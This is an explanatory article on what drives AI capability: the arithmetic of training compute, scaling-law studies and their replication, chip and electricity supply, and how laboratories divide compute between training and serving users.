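# Compute, training iterations and generality as drivers of AI capability

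## The three factors and how they are related

One explanation of why artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable involves three factors. Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train and run a system. Training iterations are the many small corrections that improve a system's predictions. Generality is the range of tasks that the finished system can do at a stated level. The three are different kinds of thing, and the first two overlap because the calculation done in training iterations counts towards total compute.

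### How a model learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has a hundred billion or more of them. The weights start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful.

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study mostly by researchers at OpenAI, used about 16 billion words of web text, which came to 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually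 came next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the study's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

Training lowers the loss in steps. The model first predicts every next token in a batch, which is a fixed amount of text. The training program then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would have made the loss on that batch smaller, and moves all the parameters slightly in that direction. That is one training iteration, or step, and the next one starts from the parameters it left behind. (The word "iteration" also has a looser use, for a new release of a product. A new release may contain a million training iterations, or hardly any.)

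By default, Kaplan and colleagues trained their models for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each. That is about 131 billion tokens, nearly six times as many as their dataset contained, so the models processed the same text repeatedly. The number of tokens a model processes can therefore be much larger than the number in its dataset.

Predicting a large body of text in this way is pretraining, the first phase of making a model. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule grades the attempts. Each update then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from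 an automatic check of whether the answer works. Reinforcement learning also has iterations, but the model has to produce the attempts before it can learn from them.

Loss measures how well a model predicts, which few people outside a laboratory care about for its own sake. Claims about capability usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions. But some models have trained on the questions later used to test them, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between good test results and weaker performance in real work. When someone credits a factor with a gain in capability, it therefore matters whether the gain was in loss, benchmark scores or useful work, because one can improve without the others.

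### A resource, a process and a property of the result

Compute here means the amount of calculation, though the word can also refer to the chips themselves. It is a resource that developers can buy, save, or move from one project to another. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed and describes a chip rather than a training run. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives about 700,000 operations for training the Perceptron, a 1957 network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, and an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

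Compute is a resource, and training iterations are the process that uses it up. Nobody can stockpile iterations. They also have no standard size, because a step for a small model on a small batch may use a thousandth of the compute that a step uses in another training run.

Generality is a property of the trained model. A developer can buy more chips or train for longer, but can only change generality indirectly, such as by adjusting the mix of training data, and then measure how wide a range of tasks the model handles. It is therefore odd to call generality a driver. The case for doing so is that breadth may cause further gains. For example, a system that can do many kinds of work may help with AI research or earn the money that pays for the next system. That is a claim about feedback over time, and it needs different evidence from the claim that more compute gives better models.

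### Where the breakdown comes from

The nearest published ancestor of the three factors is a longer list by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the version that appears in Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot:

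1. how much raw compute there is;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad;
4. how long training lasts;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable while it trains.

Compute is the first item on Amodei's list, and training iterations roughly correspond to the fourth. The list includes the breadth of the training data, which is an input, rather than generality. Amodei argues that broad data produced a broad result when OpenAI moved from its first GPT model to GPT-2. A breakdown that lists generality as a factor therefore treats an outcome as a cause.

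Amodei has not published the document containing the list, and his recollections of it differ. Patel had asked him about it in August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He named the number of parameters, did not mention training time, and added "symmetries", meaning that a network's design should suit the structure of its data. He could not remember the seventh item and said that there could as well have been nine, or five. A passage from the original, quoted by Roose in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, compares making an intelligent system to growing a snowflake. Compute is the raw material, parameters are the size of the chamber, and waiting long enough stands for "quantity of experience". In that passage, at least, training time and the amount of data are the same thing. The list is best read as an experienced researcher's checklist,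 not a measured division of credit. Its author also now runs a company whose business depends on scaling being right.

The standard division is instead into compute, algorithms and data. It was in print by 2018, when OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* opened with it. Amodei co-wrote that piece too and advised on the study by Kaplan and colleagues, so these early sources are not independent. Bengio and colleagues use the same three headings in 2026. In their account, compute includes the hardware and infrastructure used for calculation. Algorithmic advances let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, and sometimes make new abilities possible. Data covers everything a model trains on, including artificially generated text, and both its amount and its quality matter.

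| | Amodei's list, 2026 version | Compute, algorithms, data | Compute, iterations, generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of training | yes | only within compute and data | yes |
| Quantity of data | yes | yes | only through iterations |
| Breadth and quality of data | yes | within data | no |
| Training objective | yes | within algorithms | no |
| Numerical stability | yes, twice | within algorithms | no |
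| Better methods in general | set aside as minor | yes | no |
| Breadth of what the system can do | no | no | yes |

The standard division leaves out the length of training because compute and data already cover it, and generality because it is not an input. Both omissions are defensible, but the gaps in the last column are more serious because it omits both algorithms and data quality. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. If that is roughly right, a breakdown without algorithms omits a source of progress about as large as compute.

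Amodei's view on this point is more moderate than his slogan about cleverness. In 2023 Patel suggested to him that the network designs in use when he wrote the document would never have matched Anthropic's models of that year, however large the networks were. Amodei agreed that those designs had a structural weakness, since they could not look back over the whole of a long text. But he described the better design, the transformer, as removing an obstacle to compute rather than as a separate source of capability. The disagreement is partly about labels. If a change lets a developer get the same model with a quarter of the compute, any explanation of progress has to account for that fourfold gain, whether the change is called an invention or the removal of an obstacle.

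### The rule for training compute

The relation between compute and iterations is not a matter of opinion, because there is a simple formula for it. Each time a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication (the incoming number times the parameter) and one addition (the product joins a running sum). A model with N parameters therefore spends about 2N FLOP on a prediction. Learning from the token costs twice as much again. The training program has to carry the error back through the layers, at about 2N, and also has to work out how each parameter should change, at another 2N. The total is 6N per token. For D tokens,

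C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute. The tokens arrive in batches, with one batch for each step, so D = B × S, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of steps. Hence

C ≈ 6 × N × B × S

which is the form that Kaplan and colleagues give. Iterations are the S. They are one of the numbers that one multiplies together to get compute.

A hypothetical model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion), trained on 10^13 tokens (10 trillion) in batches of 10^7 tokens (10 million), needs 10^13 ÷ 10^7 = 10^6 steps. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is modest by the standards of the largest developers. The estimate for GPT-4 is 3.5 times as high, and Bengio and colleagues think that the biggest runs have passed 10^26 FLOP.

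With twice the compute, the developer could train a model with twice the parameters, double the batch size, or run two million steps instead of one million. Only the last option changes the number of iterations. In a real training run from 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, at their default settings. The illustrative run uses about 5,000 times as much compute but only four times as many steps, so nearly all of the difference comes from the compute used per step.

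The same formula explains much of the difference between Amodei's two lists. If a model is trained on each token once, compute and the number of parameters determine how long training lasted, while compute and the number of tokens determine the size of the model, so listing them all separately adds no information.

The rule is an approximation that is most accurate for pretraining a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Some models send each token through only part of the network, so N should count only the parameters in use. The rule also leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to earlier ones. According to the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, this adds a fraction equal to the length of the passage in tokens divided by twelve times the network's width (the number of values it carries for each token). With a width of 10,000, which would suit the illustrative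 model, passages of 1,000 tokens add less than 1 percent, while passages of 120,000 tokens would double the compute. The rule also doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, because generating the attempts uses compute before any update takes place.

Within those limits, the arithmetic works well. OpenAI checked it on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Counting operations, with the same factor of six, gave about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Working from the hardware (two graphics chips running for five to six days at a third of their top speed) gave 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI claimed that its estimates as a whole were accurate only to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the quantities differ by factors of thousands. One step of the illustrative run uses more than ten times as much compute as AlexNet's entire training.

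### What "separate driver" could mean

Iterations could be a separate driver of capability even if they are a factor within compute, because "separate" has more than one sense.

In the weakest sense, a factor is separate if a developer can vary it alone. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei told Fridman that when he began working on speech recognition in 2014, he saw network size and the amount of data as independent dials. Later in the interview he compared size, training time and data to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had measured something similar. Their models improved predictably when size and data grew together, but the returns shrank when only one grew; a model eight times larger needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty. A developer can therefore vary size or data alone, but doing so soon stops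 being worthwhile. Doubling the number of training iterations with everything else fixed also doubles the compute, so one cannot tell which of them brought the gain. A cleaner comparison holds compute fixed and offsets the extra iterations with a smaller model or smaller batches.

A factor may also be separate because it has its own limit. Training steps must run in order, since each starts from the parameters the last one produced. With more chips, a developer can process a bigger batch at each step but cannot run successive steps at the same time. OpenAI described a limit of this sort in 2018, when it wrote that larger training runs had been of limited value between 2014 and 2016 because spreading the work over more chips brought diminishing returns. If compute can be plentiful while useful steps are scarce, then iterations should be treated as a separate factor in the explanation, even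 though the formula includes them in compute.

In the most demanding sense, a driver of AI capability accounts for a share of the progress that no other factor accounts for. Training compute already includes the number of training iterations, so an account that credits each with a separate share of the gains counts the iterations twice unless it first removes them from compute. When two factors each need the other, the share credited to either depends on which was scarcer at the start.

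If capability means performance on a broad set of benchmarks, then a broader model is more capable by definition, and the claim that generality drives capability is circular. The claim is informative if it means that the breadth of today's systems makes later gains come faster than they would from equally strong but narrower systems.

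## Chips, electricity and the supply of compute

The 6 × N × D rule gives the amount of calculation that a training run needs. How long the run takes, and whether a developer can do it at all, depends on the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of FLOP/s a chip could do if its arithmetic circuits never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 percent utilisation sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 20,000 such chips sustain 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The illustrative run from the previous section needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so it takes these chips 750,000 seconds, or about nine days. The run has a million steps, so each step lasts three quarters of a second.

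### From chips to FLOP

An AI chip consists of a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined into one unit in a manufacturing stage called advanced packaging. The memory keeps the model's parameters close to the processor's circuits, which can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so it is split across many chips that exchange partial results over a network throughout every training step. The chips must also combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step can start, so one slow link can leave thousands of them idle.

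This kind of waiting explains why utilisation falls well short of 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, gives an idea of the losses when a finished AI model serves users. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware. The chips reached about 65 percent of their stated calculation speed and 30 percent of their stated memory speed.

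The chips also need a building, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts and about $25,000. Twenty thousand of them cost $500 million and draw 14 megawatts, before cooling. Over nine days they use about 3,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $300,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chips last four years, nine days of use accounts for about $3 million of their purchase price. Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost, but a site without enough of it cannot run the chips.

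### What made training runs bigger

Epoch AI measured how much of the growth in training compute came from chip speed, number of chips and training time. It fitted an exponential trend to each, using models released from 2018 onwards that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. It repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how far the results varied.

| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
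|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

The shares come from logarithms, because the factors multiply and one doubling should earn as much credit as another. The natural logarithms of the three medians are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which add up to 1.29, and each share is one of these divided by the total. (The rounded shares come to 101 percent.)

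The three medians multiply to 3.6, while the direct estimate of growth in training compute is 4.2 per year. Epoch attributes the difference to gaps in the data, since different models lack figures for different factors. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, which is not significantly different from the direct estimate. Utilisation could count as a fourth factor. It rose by about 10 percent a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7 percent of the growth, but Epoch left it out because the sample was so small. The results also depend somewhat on the choice of models. When only the five largest at any time are included, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth.

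About a third of the growth therefore came from longer runs. That third did not necessarily come from more training iterations, since a developer can also use the extra time for bigger steps. The shares describe where the compute came from, not how much it improved the models.

Extra training time is the cheapest of the three factors because it needs no new hardware. But if training runs grow 1.53 times longer each year, they become about eight times longer in five years, and the think tank IFP expects developers to reach the limits of this approach soon.

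### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch calls this measure imperfect because it uses the chips' specifications on paper. It is still the best available, and nearly all public figures on supply use it. Most of those figures come from Epoch, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

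According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

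The early surge was possible partly because the industry could draw on existing chip production. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs, though such a switch can only happen once. The same article says the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022, which is probably far too high. An older estimate by Epoch AI, based on quarterly sales of each chip, has total capacity growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, which comes to a factor of less than 200 over the same period of just over four years.

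The average dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, Epoch AI reports. Performance per dollar changed little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. If sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a separate figure that fits this, with capital spending at the largest cloud companies rising by about 70 percent a year. By this rough estimate, more than half of the growth in supply comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

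The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the 20,000 chips in the example are H100s, Colossus 2 has 75 times as much computing power. It could do the illustrative run in under three hours if a developer could spread the work across the whole site, which is usually impossible for reasons related to batch size. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is a 3.3-fold increase each year, which is faster than the growth in chip sales.

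Construction is slow by comparison. Epoch AI currently puts the typical time to build a one-gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years. The sites it had tracked ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the one-year figure was xAI's projection for its own project. Epoch AI takes the dates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures for large American sites. At the typical pace, a gigawatt site that breaks ground at the end of 2026 would be ready in early 2029. Its owner has to commit the money long before anyone knows what the models of 2029 will require or how much revenue they will generate.

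### How training outgrew supply

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. It is not obvious how this was possible if chip sales grow by a factor of only 2.5 a year.

Longer runs account for much of the difference. Without training time, the other two factors in Epoch's decomposition, 1.41 and 1.69, multiply to about 2.4 a year, which is close to the growth in sales. Epoch AI found almost the same rate in a separate dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, where the leading machines' performance grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. The match is rough because the periods differ and the decomposition covers more than language models. Still, it suggests that the hardware behind the largest runs grew at about the pace of supply, and that developers got much of the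 remaining growth in compute by training for longer.

The leading laboratories have also been taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. That spending was growing about 4 times a year, compared with 3 times at OpenAI.

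A laboratory can also enlarge a training run by moving chips from experiments and from serving users. The biggest run in Epoch's published summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed assumed in the example, OpenAI's whole stock of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have done that much computation in a little over eight days. The largest runs could therefore still grow a great deal in this way.

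All of these methods have limits. Developers may have reached a similar limit before. Epoch AI found that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed around 2018, to a factor of 4.2 a year. One possible explanation is that experiments before then were small compared with the hardware available, and runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation, and the date and size of the slowdown depend on which models it includes.

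Epoch AI works through an example in which two companies with 20 percent of the world's compute quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent within five. But the world total grew only 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If that rate continues, the two companies would need all of the world's AI compute in less than four years.

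After that, total spending would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year for the largest runs to keep growing 5-fold a year, assuming performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Epoch puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, or 3 percent of the American economy. If it grew 3.4-fold a year, it would reach about $38 trillion after three years, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. If spending stayed flat, compute would still grow, though more slowly, because companies would add chips every year and the chips would keep improving. But the past trend in training compute cannot continue for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

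The trend may already have changed. Epoch has had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025, so the factor of 5 describes the early 2020s better than it describes 2026.

### What is scarce at the end of 2026

Compute is clearly scarce. Epoch AI reported that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and its *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply in November. It is harder to say which input is the bottleneck.

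Chip production could limit the supply of compute. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the chips. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, discuss logic chips, memory and power as the three bottlenecks. The discussion forecasts an enormous shortage of memory and expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, but it forecasts that power in the United States "will not be a problem".

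The figures for electricity partly support that view. American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of generating capacity in the United States, 2.5 percent in China, 25 percent in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. Generation is therefore unlikely to limit the total in the United States and China, where most of the building happens, though it would elsewhere. But each site also needs a connection to the grid, and Epoch adds that demand for power restricts where companies can put gigawatt data centres even within a country.

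If power or buildings were scarcer than chips, finished chips would probably pile up in storage, but there is little evidence on whether they do. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware after delivery, and by the end of the year it took weeks. This suggests that chips are scarcer, but it is year-old evidence from one company. Epoch AI does not know how many of the chips sold worldwide are running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. In the second case, power and construction could well be the main constraint.

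Sales data also cannot show which part of chip production, such as memory or packaging, is limiting supply, because Epoch AI counts finished chips. The data do show that production can still rise quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI found that the computing power Broadcom shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the new chips were also more powerful.

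Money does not seem to have been the immediate limit in 2026. In his interview with the head of SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel put the planned capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion. He estimated that this would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of compute for a year, far more than anyone could bring into operation in that time, so much of the money must be going into later capacity. Money could still become the limit soon. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 and now takes up most of their operating profits.

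Chip production, including memory, will most likely limit the world's total compute at the end of 2026, while grid connections and construction limit particular sites. OpenAI seems to be planning as if it can overcome the site limits. It had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. But the company made this forecast about itself while raising money, so it is weak evidence that the power will be available.

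### Where the compute goes

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips uses only some of them to train its next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied developers had for all purposes in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
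| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million that may have been in operation worldwide. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because these companies also use their chips for other things, such as ranking posts and advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. OpenAI's figure is more reliable because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power grew faster, quadrupling in each of those years, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

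OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between developing models and serving users, after giving a larger share to development in 2024. Most of the development compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs of released models. If that was still true in 2025, final training took less than a quarter of the company's compute. Figures for final training runs therefore leave out most of the compute a laboratory uses, including its experiments, which matters for any claim that experiments drive progress.

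A chip's peak speed predicts its performance least well when it is serving users. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes a second. One reading takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether it produces a token for one user or for several hundred at once, so serving many users together is much cheaper per user.

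But each user also needs a cache, which is a store of intermediate results for the text so far, and the chips must read it again for every new token. In the example, each user's cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and would take about 9 gigabytes for 262,000. Texts of that length are common when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself and keeping a record of what it has done. For this kind of work, memory size and speed often matter more than arithmetic speed.

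In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for serving AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1), while peak computing power had grown by a factor of 2.6. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch's index estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Blackwell chips explain most of the gap between the two growth rates, because by mid-2026 they made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73 percent of its capacity for agents. On this index, one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip, can serve as many agents as eight of the company's older H200s.

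The index does not account for software quality. When Epoch tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half of the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change. But if newer chips fall further short than older ones, perhaps because their software is less mature, the true growth was below 4.6.

Even a factor of 4.6 is probably not enough to keep up with demand. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, based on the number Google processes and an estimate for all providers. These are imperfect proxies, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the tokens are. Companies can respond by raising prices, offering smaller models or moving chips from training to serving. The pressure to do so may well increase, because the jump to Blackwell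 was unusually large. Epoch expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Rubin platform, to raise capacity per chip by a factor of about 2.2.

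## How training iterations improve prediction

A training run of a million steps repeats one short calculation a million times. For a tiny model, that calculation is easy to do by hand.

### One step by hand

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four words ("mat", "sofa", "roof" and "moon") and must predict the next word after "The cat sat on the". The model gives each word a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all four. At first the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.40 and "mat" only 0.20. The next word in the text is "mat", so the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61.

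For each number in the model, the gradient shows how quickly the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. With softmax, the gradient for a word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 if that word was the right one. The gradient for "mat" is therefore negative, so a higher score for "mat" would lower the loss. The training program multiplies each score's gradient by the learning rate, which is 0.5 here, and subtracts the result from the score.

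| Word | Probability before | Gradient | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.200 | −0.80 | +0.40 | 0.305 |
| sofa | 0.400 | +0.40 | −0.20 | 0.334 |
| roof | 0.300 | +0.30 | −0.15 | 0.264 |
| moon | 0.100 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0.097 |

The loss on this word falls from 1.61 to 1.19. "Sofa" is still slightly more probable than "mat", but another step or two would put "mat" ahead.

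In a real network, the scores are outputs produced by parameters in many layers. Backpropagation starts from the same differences between probabilities and right answers, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards through the layers and find a gradient for every parameter. The program averages these gradients over the whole batch, so a step can make the model worse on some passages while making it better on average.

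The learning rate usually changes during a run. A high rate makes quick progress early on, and a low one lets the parameters settle at the end. Kaplan and colleagues raised the rate steadily over the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. This schedule later turned out to have affected their conclusions.

### Why the loss cannot reach zero

If "mat" were always the right answer, repeating the step would push its probability towards 1 and the loss towards zero. But the same words can have different continuations. Suppose that, across all the training text, "mat" follows half the time, "sofa" a quarter of the time, and "roof" and "moon" an eighth each. The model minimises its average loss by giving exactly those probabilities, at which point the gradients from the different continuations average to zero.

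The average loss at that point is ½ × ln 2 + ¼ × ln 4 + ¼ × ln 8, or 1.21. No amount of training can lower this average, though the loss on a single word can be lower, as it was for "mat" after the update. With its starting probabilities, the model would have an average loss of 1.47 on such text, so training could lower it by at most 0.26.

This floor is called the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text, and it depends on the context. If an earlier sentence had mentioned that the house had no sofa, the next word would have been easier to guess and the floor lower. The floor also depends on the kind of text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so floors from different datasets are hard to compare.

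### Two formulas for the effect of many steps

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss during training, for models that never run short of new text:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

N is the number of parameters and S is the number of steps, adjusted for batch size. Because of the exponents, doubling the steps divides the step term by 1.69, while doubling the parameters divides the model-size term by only 1.05. The step term falls to 0.17 after 21,000 steps and 0.03 after 210,000, after which training longer gains little. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models. The best number of steps grew only with the 0.03 power of compute, so a run with a thousand times the compute needed about 1.2 times as many steps.

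If that were right, the number of training iterations would hardly matter to progress. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a very different conclusion. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. If each step uses new text and the batch size stays the same, doubling the tokens doubles the steps, so the third term reflects both the amount of data and the number of iterations. The formula can't separate the benefit of more steps from the benefit of more text.

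Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger, whereas the earlier advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

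Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have had a lower loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes that later studies found: how researchers counted parameters, how long they spent raising the learning rate, and whether they tuned the settings separately for each model size. All of these affect small models most, and Kaplan and colleagues trained mostly small models.

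The mistake probably wasted a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that switching to the new balance cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The estimate assumes that developers followed the old balance and then switched to the new one, but for many models it isn't known which they followed.

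### The replication

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways, and one of them, the fitted formula, didn't agree with the other two. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which they had trained with 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the discrepancy at Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again:

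L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / D^0.3658

This version implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The published constants were also rounded too much. The published uncertainty interval was suspiciously narrow, since one that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

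The new constants are still rough. The standard error is 0.03 for the floor and 1,293 for the constant in the data term, which is estimated at 2,085. Reading the losses off the chart adds some error too, because each loss can be read from the colour scale only to within about 0.01.

### What another million steps would gain

For the illustrative run (100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens, a million steps), the refitted formula gives the loss below, along with the loss after doubling the tokens or the parameters:

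| | Floor | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1.8172 | 0.0720 | 0.0366 | 1.9258 |
| Twice the tokens | 1.8172 | 0.0720 | 0.0284 | 1.9176 |
| Twice the parameters | 1.8172 | 0.0566 | 0.0366 | 1.9104 |

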